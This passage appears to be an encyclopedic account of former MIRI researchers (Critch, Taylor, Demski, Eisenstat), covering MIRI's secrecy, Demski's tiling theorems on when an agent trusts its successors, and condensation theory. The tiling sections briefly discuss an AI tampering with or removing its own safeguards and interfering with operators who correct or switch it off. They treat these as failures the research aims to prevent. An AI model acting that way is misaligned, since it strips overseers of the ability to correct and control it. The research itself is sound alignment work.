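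Logicians have continued to use the result. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes it as a solution to the Löbian obstacle that makes use of Löb's theorem, and proposes logics that avoid the obstacle differently. Whether agents built on those logics would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is still open. "Solution" seems too strong for what Critch did. The original obstacle was that a machine cannot prove that everything its successor proves is true. FairBot never has to prove anything so general, so Critch found a use for the theorem without showing how one machine could trust another's proofs.

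### Critch's later work

At CHAI, Critch still studied the game theory of programs with readable code, along with protocols for joint ownership of AI systems, but his main interest moved from single agents to society as a whole. He taught a Berkeley course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence in 2018 and co-wrote a long survey of research directions for preventing AI from destroying humanity. He had chosen to work on extreme risks because few researchers were willing to discuss them, and said he might go back to studying AI's benefits if the risks began to get enough attention. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists his focus as societal-scale safety and governance in its profile *Andrew Critch*.

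In 2021 he co-founded a company, Encultured AI, which now does business as HealthcareAgents. By spring 2022 he was running it full-time and had cut his work at CHAI to about one day a week. He therefore did about four years of full-time research in his academic post.

Critch also helped build institutions that support other researchers. He founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps research groups with their operations. He also designed the system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used to turn the judgements of several grant recommenders into donations. SFF donated to MIRI in 2020, so Critch was still influencing how this kind of research was funded several years after he left.

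### Jessica Taylor

After finishing a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, Taylor chose between machine-learning research at Google and alignment research at MIRI. She joined MIRI in 2015, for a lower salary, because she thought alignment was the more important problem. She co-wrote "Logical Induction" with four others, and by 2016 she was leading MIRI's second research agenda, on machine learning. Her departure was therefore probably a large part of the shift in priorities that MIRI reported in 2017.

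One of her ideas at MIRI was the quantilizer, an agent designed not to look for the best possible plan. An agent that searches hard enough for the plan with the highest score may find one that its designers never considered and would hate. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as what a person might do in its place. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. No action can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so the expected harm can be at most ten times as great. This guarantee is useful if the trusted source is very safe.

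Taylor also worked on reflective oracles. AIXI cannot consider worlds that contain it, and reflective oracles offer a way around this limit. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Agents that use it can reason about a world containing other, equally powerful agents.

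### Taylor's account of research conditions

Taylor described her time at MIRI in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), four years after leaving. She does not say outright why she left, but comes closest when she remarks that the social effects of shorter AI timelines mattered to her later decisions. As timelines shortened, research at MIRI became much more secret, and she learned almost nothing about the projects many of her colleagues were working on.

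According to Taylor, MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project would then have to reveal that it existed. They were to discuss their work with an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. She also disagreed with the leadership about how soon AGI would arrive. When she considered writing a blog post with her own estimate, people discouraged her, saying that open discussion within their circle would bring dangerous AI closer.

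Two months later, in *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor broadened the criticism. (An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread.) She argued that MIRI was putting secrecy ahead of reasonably fast progress, a losing strategy if safety research was meant to advance faster than the research that makes AI more powerful. MIRI had also withheld some mathematics about threats and binding commitments, mostly without specifying the harm it might do. Because the information needed to judge whether the secrecy was justified was also secret, employees and donors had to trust the leadership's judgment.

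Nate Soares, who had been Taylor's manager, replied in public. He believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, praised her research and was sorry that her time at MIRI had ended badly. But he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him, as he thought had happened regularly before she left. For example, Taylor had written that he often spoke of the need for a plan to avert the danger from AI, and that such a plan might be to have a limited AI design the technology for copying a human mind into a computer. Soares said that this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he had no great confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity and not MIRI. Taylor thanked him, replied that she had meant the plan only as an example, and added a link to his comment.

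Taylor and Soares also gave different accounts of a conversation about building AGI. Taylor recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build it were probably already available and encouraging her to work out how they fitted together. She thought it was absurd to expect this of her. Soares replied that he had not meant to say the pieces were probably available, and that he had not expected either of them to find a workable design.

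In his reply, Soares gives examples of what he meant in particular conversations, but these do not include the rule against asking colleagues about their work, the part of Taylor's account that matters most for the research. MIRI later defended its private-by-default policy by arguing that researchers think more freely if nothing will reach outsiders, but this does not support secrecy between colleagues. A small field loses a lot if the few people who can check an idea never hear about it. Still, the rule is known mainly from one person's memory of events four years earlier.

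Taylor had a severe mental health crisis in October 2017, after leaving MIRI, and she believes that the pressure and secrecy there contributed to it. Others disputed her explanation of the causes. She also wrote that she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, and that she had done some of her best research there.

### Forecasting and the Median Group

After leaving MIRI, Taylor did the kind of forecasting that people had discouraged her from publishing. The Median Group, a small research organisation, was producing similar work by 2018, but whether she helped found it is unconfirmed.

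One of the group's models treats progress in AI as an accumulation of insights. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* defines an insight as an advance in understanding that makes machines more capable without using more resources. This definition is meant to separate progress in ideas from the effect of spending more on computing power. AlphaGo had raised the question at MIRI of how many new ideas AGI still needed, and the model addresses that question directly. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as an insight and guess how many are missing.

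In 2018, the group built another model to test a proposed route to AGI that its members had found surprising. The result depends partly on how much harder it is to learn to act in the real world than to learn Go, which nobody has a good way to estimate. The group called the result rough and published its data so that readers could try other numbers.

Taylor also continued to write about decision theory, including an essay on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. She argued that trying to get more for oneself in such a game is the same as looking for ways to hurt the others. She thought the common comparison to diners who each want a larger slice of a pie was misleading, because nothing in a zero-sum game has value outside the pie. By 2021 she was also more interested in sociology, and thought people in her circle should discuss it more and psychology less.

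### The other early departures

The destinations of LaVictoire, Ryan Carey and Marcello Herreshoff are unconfirmed. Neither Carey nor Herreshoff was on MIRI's out-of-date list of research staff from December 2024, so both had probably left before the team ended.

| Researcher | Left MIRI | Next work | Continued in theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch | 2017 | CHAI, then his own AI company | yes, later part-time |
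| Jessica Taylor | by July 2017 | AI forecasting and essays | yes, alongside other subjects |
| Patrick LaVictoire | by July 2017 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Ryan Carey | probably before June 2024 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Marcello Herreshoff | probably before June 2024 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |

Of the five, only Critch is confirmed to have taken an academic post, and only he is confirmed to have moved to an AI company. None is confirmed to have given up research altogether.

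## Abram Demski's work on trust between agents

Abram Demski lost his job when the team ended in June 2024 but continued the same research. He has a doctorate in computer science from the University of Southern California, attended his first MIRI workshop in 2012 and worked at MIRI full-time from 2017. In August 2024, he wrote that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on roughly as before. His main subject is tiling, which he also describes as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. When he drew up a budget for 2025, he knew of nobody else still working on it apart from the students he was about to take on.

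### Grants and donations

Demski spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the discussions that ended with the team's departure, and then on grant applications and job hunting. In August, still without a grant, he opened a Patreon page where supporters could pay him monthly. He did not expect it to become his main income, though he would have preferred having many small supporters to regularly justifying his work in applications. Readers urged him to add more expensive tiers, and someone promptly took the $500 one. By the time he wrote his budget, Patreon brought in about $2,000 a month.

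Demski estimated that he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere and asked donors for 60% of that, or $124,800 for a year of full-time work. Health insurance for himself and one dependant added $19,200, bringing the total to $144,000. He thought he could manage on $100,000 with some compromises. His office took up half his bedroom, and a separate one might have made him more productive, but he did not expect funding above $180,000 to increase his productivity further.

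The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Demski $10,000 while it considered his application, then turned it down. The Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker, had not given him a definite answer. A private donor then agreed to support him, and Demski expected about $100,000. Settling on a way to transfer the money took about six months and some lawyers' fees. They chose to send it through Manifund, a site that passes donations on to individual projects. With a year of Patreon income at the earlier rate, he would have had about $124,000, somewhat less than his budget.

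In January 2026 Demski reported that grants and donations had funded his work for 2025 and 2026, and he began seeking money for 2027. The 2026 donors and any grant for 2027 are unconfirmed. MATS's *Abram Demski* described him as an independent researcher in March 2026. MATS later listed him as a research scientist at AFFINE, a network that seeks funds for former MIRI researchers, but it is unclear whether the post is paid.

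### What trust means

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats an agent as a series of moments, with one decision in each. One moment trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. A property tiles if earlier moments trust later ones no matter what opportunities they have to make changes that might remove the property.

When a reader asked whether tiling meant something like high-fidelity copying, Demski replied that an AI might keep the features that make it safe and radically change everything else. He said the difficulty is trusting something at least as intelligent as yourself when you cannot predict in detail what it will do. This also applies to an agent's own future self, because for an embedded agent that self is "just another part of the environment", as Demski and Garrabrant put it.

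Demski has several uses in mind for a theory of trust. An AI system that trusts its later versions has no reason to tamper with their safeguards. Designers need this trust even if they never intend the system to rewrite itself, because if a system would remove its safeguards whenever it could, they would have to make sure it never could. The theory could also help people work out when they can justifiably trust an AI's decisions. An AI that trusted its operators in the same sense would not try to interfere when they corrected it or switched it off. Tiling is also a test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends adopting a different theory is in some sense inconsistent.

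### Proof and the weaker successor

Early work on tiling studied agents that reason by formal proof. For such an agent, trusting a successor means proving that the successor's conclusions will be true, as LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains. The Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from proving this about a successor as strong as itself. A strong system can prove a weaker one sound, so the agent could build a successor that reasons in a weaker system. But that successor would need a still weaker successor, so each generation would lose reasoning power even as its hardware improved. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes another way around the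 obstacle, which is to let the successor think but not act. The original agent then has to approve particular conclusions but never has to give general permission. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its own code.

Also in 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski and colleagues set out to show this for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent only has to expect no gain from changing its successor, rather than prove the successor right about everything.

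### A coin toss that makes an agent rewrite itself

An agent may have good reason to distrust its future self even without Löb's theorem. Suppose someone who can perfectly predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for $100. On tails, the predictor gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. Vladimir Nesov published this problem, called counterfactual mugging, in 2009.

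Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. Now the coin lands heads. The $10,000 is no longer available, so paying simply costs $100, and an agent that updates on what it has seen will refuse. Its earlier self could see this coming. Offered the chance before the toss to rewrite its code so that it would pay on heads, it would accept, and would expect to be $4,950 better off. The usual way of making decisions, which is to update on the evidence and then maximise expected utility, therefore fails to tile.

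An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that looks best before the evidence arrives and keeps to it afterwards. It pays, so its earlier self has nothing to correct. Keeping to a policy also matters for threats. A country may deter an attack by promising to retaliate, but once the attack has come, retaliation may only add to the harm. An agent that reconsiders at that point will not retaliate, and if others can foresee this, the threat will not deter them. An updateless agent can make the threat credible without any special means of binding itself.

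Paying looks less sensible if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Suppose the predictor looks up one distant binary digit, asks for $100 because of its value, and comes back every week about the same digit. Under the usual assumptions, an updateless agent keeps paying every week forever, to benefit in a world where that digit of π is different. Most people would want to stop at some point, and a theory in which the agent never stops has trouble accounting for learning.

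### What "Understanding Trust" proves

Demski drafted "Understanding Trust" in 2024 for the first Iliad conference, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025). The paper's three main theorems concern two versions of updateless decision theory. Wei Dai introduced the theory in 2009 and devised both versions.

Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy in a single calculation. A policy specifies a response to everything the agent might observe. Demski and colleagues prove in a few lines that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. If one policy has a robot alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, another has it only pretend to, then act as the altered robot would have. If the world rewards agents only for their outward behaviour, both policies are worth the same, so the robot gains nothing by rewriting itself.

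The condition about outward behaviour is a *fairness* assumption. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could walk in another direction, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++. Every tiling theorem probably needs some assumption of this kind, because otherwise the world could punish agents for tiling.

Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this theorem. An agent that makes all its decisions in one calculation never has to trust a later one, and no powerful machine could work out in advance how to respond to every situation. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had set a stricter requirement, their Vingean principle, by which a tiling result should allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do and has to trust it on general grounds. People trust chess programs in this way, expecting them to win without knowing which moves they will make.

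Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, is closer to what the principle requires. It chooses one response at a time and remains uncertain about the others, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, an agent might press a red or a green button, lose its memory of doing so, and then choose again, knowing that this is the second choice. It receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability q, then green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars, so it presses red whenever q is below one third. An agent in this position would choose to rewrite itself to press green both times.

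The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent will also judge each response in that policy at least as good as its own response. Under this assumption, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But this amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what the theorem was supposed to explain. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

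### The third theorem

Their third theorem gives a better result. Suppose a robot makes one choice in the morning and another in the evening, and the best pair of choices is worth 10. In the morning, it could hardwire a rule that forces it to recharge its battery in the evening. The theorem allows such a rewrite only if it changes one response to one situation and doesn't set off further rewrites.

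1. Soldering in the rule is worth as much as pretending to solder while already being a robot that will recharge in the evening. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. Pretending and then recharging is one possible pair of choices, so it is worth at most 10.
3. If the robot supposes that its evening self will make the evening choice from the best pair, it expects to get at least 10 by choosing well in the morning.
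4. The robot is certain that this is also the choice its evening self will judge best.
5. The robot is certain that its evening self will do what it judges best. Leaving the evening alone is therefore worth at least 10, and the rule cannot improve on that.

The robot trusts its evening self because it knows how that self decides, so it does not have to know whether it will recharge. The Vingean principle requires this kind of trust.

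Step 3 is the weak point. The robot may not know which choice is best, but it has to either know or overestimate how good the best choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they concede that it comes close to violating the principle. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and others devised a framework in 2013 that can handle this without contradiction, but no computer could run it.

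Demski and colleagues expect later theorems to allow more kinds of rewriting, though probably not every kind. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never finishes observing the consequences.

The theorem shows only that rewriting is never strictly better, so an agent might still remove a safeguard if it expected to do equally well without it. The result also depends on the agent's own expectations, so an agent with mistaken beliefs or terrible goals could satisfy the assumptions as well as a good one. A designer would have to get the goals right by other means before wanting them to last.

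Before these results, Demski knew of no tiling theorem for updateless decision theory, meaning a proof that updateless agents would endorse their own way of deciding, and he called the claim a conjecture. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thought it was probably false, arguing that an updateless agent choosing its successor at one time faces a different decision from the one it would face later. The results don't settle this disagreement, because they prove the conjecture only under certain assumptions, which may fail in the commenter's cases.

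### Agents that have not finished thinking

All three theorems concern agents that already know the logical consequences of their beliefs. Demski wants a theorem for agents that are still working those consequences out. The natural starting point is logical induction, a theory from MIRI that treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation. An updateless agent that relied on them would permanently commit itself to judgements it made when it knew least.

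Demski and colleagues look for a remedy in a variant of the coin toss, with stakes of $10 and $100. The coin has an unknown bias, and the predictor first lets you watch some practice tosses. If on tails the predictor asks what you would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, the best policy is to estimate the chance of heads from them and pay if it is below 10/11, where the expected loss equals the expected gain. If the predictor instead considers all the practice tosses you might have seen, and pays you $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, you should ignore the practice tosses and pay. An updateless agent therefore uses evidence whenever the predictor's reasoning takes that evidence into account. If it could treat the results of its own thinking the same way, a poor starting point would do less damage.

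The difficulty is defining what counts as an observation for an agent that learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's complete state of belief. But a statement listing all of a logical inductor's current prices is much longer than any statement it has yet priced, so the inductor has no probability for its own next state. Sam Eisenstat, Demski's former colleague on the team, suggested extra consistency rules for these long statements. Demski had already tried to combine logical induction with updateless choice in work with Martín Soto. That work produced no tiling theorem, and he and his co-authors say the resulting decision theory was not very good. They now conjecture that a few further rules would be enough.

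In his plan for 2025, Demski said that even a correct solution might leave people no closer to knowing when to trust an AI. He expected it mainly to help an AI trust itself when somebody has already specified its values completely. He hoped to go on to agents that serve people who are unsure of their own values, and then to agents that serve several people who disagree, which would extend work by Andrew Critch. He admitted that his ideas about people and machines that do not share the same concepts were still murky. By January 2026, he had placed most of his hope for that part of the problem in Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which he reviewed in *Condensation*.

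### Actions that might damage the agent

"Understanding Trust" treats rewriting as a special class of action that always works exactly as intended. The division is less clear in real machines, because a robot that goes out in the rain to fetch a parcel may short a circuit, although fetching a parcel would not normally be called self-modification. In "Communication & Trust", his paper for the 2025 Iliad conference, Demski gave every action some chance, estimated by the agent, of disrupting the agent's computation. For the robot, soldering its own circuits then differs from fetching the parcel only in how large that chance is.

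Demski called this an incremental improvement. It describes more realistically how an agent can be altered, which is a separate problem from how well an agent can judge decisions it has not yet made.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later paper on the third theorem, addresses the second problem. Suppose the robot underestimates the value of the best pair of choices by at most ε. The rest of the proof doesn't enlarge this error, so the robot expects to gain at most ε by rewriting itself. If it faces the same choices repeatedly and learns what they are worth, the average error shrinks towards zero.

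This version needs a new assumption, that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. Suppose option A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, and option B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if the agent chooses A only in the bad case and B only in the good one, it gets 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, and learns to prefer B. The paper offers two ways to avoid the assumption: the agent can settle for a result that may not be the best possible, or it can commit itself to exploring.

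The paper has no known peer review. Its guarantee also covers only the average error, which is weaker than a safety engineer would want. The average can approach zero while the agent still makes large errors, though increasingly rarely, and a single rewrite at one of those times could remove a safeguard.

### Leaving secrecy behind

Demski's subject changed less than his working conditions. "Embedded Agency" had already covered tiling, under robust delegation, and Demski and colleagues trace the approach behind their third theorem to two MIRI interns, Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen. Eisenstat had also proved a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. Demski said in his plan that many results and ideas remained unpublished, and he made publishing some of them a major aim for 2025.

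Demski wrote that his time at MIRI had left him "somewhat burned-out" about very secret work. People there had assumed that if they found something good enough, something would happen, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought secret research was considerably slower because it lacked the feedback public research gets. He still accepted secrecy for some work, roughly the kind that could make AI dangerously capable, and he admitted it was also hard to see how public work would improve the future.

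Soares had defended private research in 2018 partly because it let people think more freely. Demski's experience counts against that defence, since he was one of the people privacy was meant to help, but neither man measured how fast the research went. Outside collaborators did help with "Understanding Trust", Demski's first public paper after leaving MIRI. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he had invited applications for a project on tiling at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work with established researchers, and noted that nobody was paying him to run it. He took four people in spring 2025: Norman Hsia, Hanna Gábor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov. Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors of the paper, and Gábor and Malov commented on a draft. A few others joined the weekly meetings, which continued after the project ended.

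As part of his plans for openness, Demski recorded most of the project's meetings, intending to publish them as a guide to his research. Progress was slow because he disliked listening to himself and found the editing difficult. The first two videos came out in January 2026, almost unedited. He made better progress with writing, publishing a post every day in November 2025 at Inkhaven, a writing programme. He found it exhausting but considered it a big success.

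The MATS training programme did not take Demski as a mentor in 2025 but did for summer 2026. He wanted students who could read and write proofs. According to MATS, he judged fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, because a student who lacked the first might prove unimportant theorems and one who lacked the second would struggle to prove any.

### Theory on a deadline

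Demski shares some of MIRI's doubts about whether there is enough time for this research. In his funding plan, he named slow progress as its biggest problem and wrote that work this abstract often takes decades to find an application. He still thought more people should attempt it, because it deals directly with when people can justifiably trust a machine and almost nobody else was working on it.

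He also has a second line of work in case the first takes too long. MATS describes it as "guessing ahead", or working out what advice a finished theory of trust might give to people who build language models, and testing that advice now. Demski counted an earlier essay, which called OpenAI's reasoning model o1 a bad idea, as work of this kind. In his plan for 2025, he put a 75% chance on spending at least 60% of his time on tiling, and a 75% chance on spending at least 30% on nearer-term work on language models. He wrote up his machine-learning ideas in January 2026, and within a week someone offered to try some experiments.

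Demski said in 2024 that he was interested in using current AI to speed up safety research. He later wrote that AI might soon be able to accelerate theoretical research like his, though perhaps too late to matter. His only confirmed use of AI so far has been to edit the videos.

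## Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts

Sam Eisenstat works on a problem that Demski called murky: people and machines may not share the same concepts. For example, someone might ask a machine to protect a forest when the machine has no concept like that of a tree. In practice, people learn words from one another, and separately trained neural networks form representations that partly match each other and human concepts. In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) set out to explain what makes this possible. His theory, condensation, gives conditions under which any two people or machines that organise the same information well must arrive at roughly the same concepts.

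Eisenstat studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo, where he did research in mathematical logic, and then worked at Google on building deep-learning models automatically, according to The Org's *Sam Eisenstat*. He joined MIRI in April 2017 and looked for parallels between theories of logical uncertainty and ordinary Bayesian reasoning. He also worked on decision theory and wrote a paper on levels of abstraction with Scott Garrabrant and four others. The date he left MIRI is unconfirmed, as are his employer and funding since the team ended in June 2024.

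It is also unconfirmed whether he began the theory at MIRI. His paper "Condensation: a theory of concepts" came out in 2025, but he could have started work on it years earlier. He has since found collaborators. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) credits Kaarel Hänni and James Cook with some of the ideas behind his programme and invites anyone making a serious effort on its open problems to contact him.

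### Storing information so that people can use it

The theory treats concepts as *latent variables*. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that someone posits to explain or organise what they observe, as a doctor posits an infection to explain a fever and a cough. The same observations usually allow many sets of latent variables, and Eisenstat wanted a way to tell good sets from bad ones.

He started from Claude Shannon's information theory, which is about recording everything in as little space as possible. It measures the information in an uncertain quantity X by its *entropy*, roughly the number of binary digits that the best code needs on average:

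H(X) = Σ P(x) × log₂(1/P(x))

A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a toss has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise.

In *Condensation*, Demski imagines that Alice keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If most are starlings, she can save ink by naming the species only when a bird isn't a starling. A computer could shorten the diary further, but it would usually scramble the entries together, and Alice would have to unpack the whole diary to look up one visit. Shannon's measure doesn't account for this inconvenience.

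Condensation measures how much someone has to read to answer questions. Demski explains the measure with an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a fixed list. The answers are in notebooks, and each notebook has tags showing which questions it helps to answer. A guest may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then fetches every notebook with a tag for any of them. The measure counts the total amount of text the clerk fetches, but not the storage space or the clerk's thinking.

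A notebook with several tags holds what those questions have in common. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained them separately, the clerk would have to carry the explanation twice for a guest who asked about both subjects. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids the repetition.

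Eisenstat's paper replaces the answers and the notebooks with random variables, and the length of a notebook with its entropy. Call the latent variables "pieces", and say that one piece is *above* another if it has all the other's tags and at least one more. The cost of a set S of questions is then

cost(S) = Σ H(piece | pieces above it)

The sum covers every piece with a tag in S. The term H(piece | pieces above it) is the entropy left in a piece once the reader knows the pieces above it, which the clerk always fetches at the same time. Eisenstat calls the sum the conditioned score. It is never lower than the entropy of the answers, for the same reason that compression has a limit. If the score equals that entropy for every S, the arrangement is a *perfect condensation*.

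### An example with three bits

Let A, B and C be the results of three separate fair coin tosses. One question, AC, asks for A and C, and another, BC, asks for B and C. There are three obvious ways to store the answers:

| Arrangement | Bits stored | Cost of AC | Cost of BC | Cost of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate answer to each question | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One compressed file | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
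| Three pieces: A, B and C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Lowest possible | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the last arrangement, A has the tag AC, B has the tag BC, and C has both tags. This arrangement has the lowest possible value in every column, so it is a perfect condensation and C is the shared concept. The compressed file is as short as possible, but a guest who wants only A and C has to read B too.

The separate answers are a less obvious failure. They take up an extra bit of storage, but the theory doesn't penalize storage, and the clerk reads only 2 bits for each answer. They do worse only when a guest asks both questions at once and the clerk reads C twice. The theory therefore depends on letting guests ask several questions together.

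The three pieces are the best arrangement for every set of questions, so they are also the best on average, whatever the guests tend to ask.

### Why good arrangements agree

Suppose someone else finds a perfect arrangement of the same three bits, with a shared piece T, a piece P used only for AC, and a piece Q used only for BC. T and P determine A and C and together hold only 2 bits, so they hold exactly the same information as A and C. For the same reason, T and Q hold exactly the same information as B and C.

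T therefore follows from A and C, and also from B and C. Since A and B are independent, T can't depend on either of them, so it depends only on C. The costs show how much of C it contains. Given T, there are 2 − H(T) bits left in P and the same number in Q. Reading everything then costs

H(T) + 2 × (2 − H(T)) = 4 − H(T)

A perfect arrangement has a score of 3, so H(T) = 1. T contains all the information in C, though the labels 0 and 1 may be swapped.

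The other pieces are less constrained. For example, P could record whether A and C match instead of recording A. It would still hold one bit, and anyone who read it with C could work out A. The arrangement would still be perfect, even though P alone would give no information about A.

Eisenstat's main theorem for perfect condensations allows for this by comparing each piece together with everything above it. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that if two arrangements are both perfect, each such bundle in one can be worked out exactly from the matching bundle in the other. In the example, P and C together always match A and C together.

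Gillen and Chiang also give the conditions that an arrangement must meet to be perfect, apart from containing enough information to answer the questions:

- The answer to any one question is enough to work out every piece that has a tag for it.
- Once the pieces above a given piece are known, it carries no information about any piece that is not below it.

Some information cannot meet these strict conditions. Suppose three questions ask for A, for B, and for whether A and B match. Any two of the answers are independent, so they have nothing in common to put in a shared piece, and the clerk has to keep all three separately. The clerk then uses 3 bits to answer a guest who asks all three questions, although 2 bits would be enough because any two answers determine the third. Demski points out that some cases of this kind do not have even an approximately perfect condensation.

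### When agreement is only approximate

Most concepts don't meet the requirement that a single answer reveal every shared piece. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with an even chance of each, and the questions are about the results of individual tosses. The natural shared piece is the direction of the bias. It holds 1 bit, and each toss adds 0.47 bits, so a question about one toss takes 1.47 bits, although the result has an entropy of only 1 bit. The excess is the uncertainty about the bias that remains after seeing the toss. It falls to about 0.14 bits for a question about three tosses and keeps shrinking with more tosses.

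Gillen and Chiang found the same pattern in a more complicated example, with 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on some sets of points but badly on most. A model that generates all the points from a single list of numbers does especially badly on small sets, because a question about one point requires the whole list. Gillen and Chiang got much better scores with a model that has separate pieces for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster, the shape that the clusters share and the random scatter of each point. The scores were still not perfect, because one point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is.

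A more general theorem in the paper, which Eisenstat calls the objectivity theorem, covers imperfect arrangements like these. Information that one person puts in one piece may be partly in neighbouring pieces in another person's arrangement. The theorem therefore compares a piece with a somewhat larger group of the other person's pieces, and it limits how much uncertainty about the piece can remain once that group is known. The limit is looser if pieces that ought to be independent still carry information about each other.

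That limit is useful only when it is small. In "Research directions", Eisenstat describes a property that makes it small, which he calls *almost perfect condensation*. There must not be too many pieces, and they must be nearly independent in the way described above. A reader must also be able to work out each piece, with little doubt, from the answers to enough of the questions it has tags for. The biased coin could meet this last requirement, because many tosses reveal the bias even though one does not.

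How closely two such arrangements agree depends on how different the tags within each one are. If no two shared pieces in either arrangement have nearly the same tags, the pieces should pair off one to one. If this is true of only one arrangement, each of its pieces should correspond to a group of pieces in the other. Even if it is true of neither, each piece in one should follow from a few pieces in the other. Eisenstat describes these results informally, without proofs, and acknowledges that his definition involves some fairly arbitrary choices.

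His own example uses a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two different dice, and each die contributes to many sums. One sum reveals little about either die, but with enough sums someone could work out each die's bias. Two people who organised the sums well should therefore both arrive at the idea of separate dice with separate biases, without seeing the dice. Eisenstat says he wants less artificial examples.

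The theory has difficulty with more natural examples because concepts often come in overlapping sizes. A picture of a tree might have one piece for the position of the whole tree and others for its branches. If the tree is much larger than any branch, an observer can judge its overall shape without looking at a particular branch, and the theory separates the concepts cleanly. But if a branch makes up much of the tree, the observer needs to see it to judge the tree's shape, and the theory no longer separates the two concepts.

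A random walk, in which something moves one step up or down at each moment, is an extreme case of this difficulty. One person might record its position halfway through, then near the middle of each half, and so on down to single steps. Someone else might do the same with different dividing points. Both descriptions are well organised, but their pieces do not match one to one. Eisenstat expects that a few positions from one record are enough to estimate any position in the other. He does not know whether this is the most that the theory can establish, or how many other cases work this way. He suggests magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism as another test, because physicists already describe them with latent variables at several scales.

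### Comparison with natural latents

John Wentworth had been working on the same problem outside MIRI. He calls his version of a shared concept a *natural latent*. Once someone knows a natural latent, the observations carry no further information about each other, and any single observation is enough to work out the latent. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents these two conditions as exactly the conditions that guarantee that one agent can translate a concept into another's terms.

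They also prove that two observations have an exact natural latent if and only if some feature of one always equals some feature of the other, and the observations are independent once that feature is known. C is such a feature of the answers to AC and BC, so the two theories agree about the example.

Condensation and natural latents differ when some information is common to all the questions and some to only a few. With two more coin tosses, D and E, three questions could ask for A, C and D; for B, C and D; and for D and E. No exact natural latent covers all three answers. Such a latent would have to follow from each answer, so it could contain only D, but the two answers that include C would still share C. Condensation tags D for all three questions and C for the two that need it. Answering any set of questions then takes the fewest possible bits.

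Gillen and Chiang worked out the general relationship between condensations and natural latents at a research residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad. In a good condensation, all the pieces with more than one tag (C and D in the example above) together form a weaker kind of natural latent, which can be determined from the observations even when any one of them is missing. If no smaller group of observations shares further structure, the condensation also yields a natural latent of the usual kind. Conversely, any approximate natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error. The theorem that two natural latents for the same observations must match is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

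Eisenstat's theory therefore covers more cases, but its guarantee for each piece is weaker. Two exact natural latents determine each other completely, whereas a piece of a condensation may match only in combination with the pieces above it. Condensation also keeps information that belongs to just one answer, such as A in the first example. Demski believes Wentworth's theory leaves this information out.

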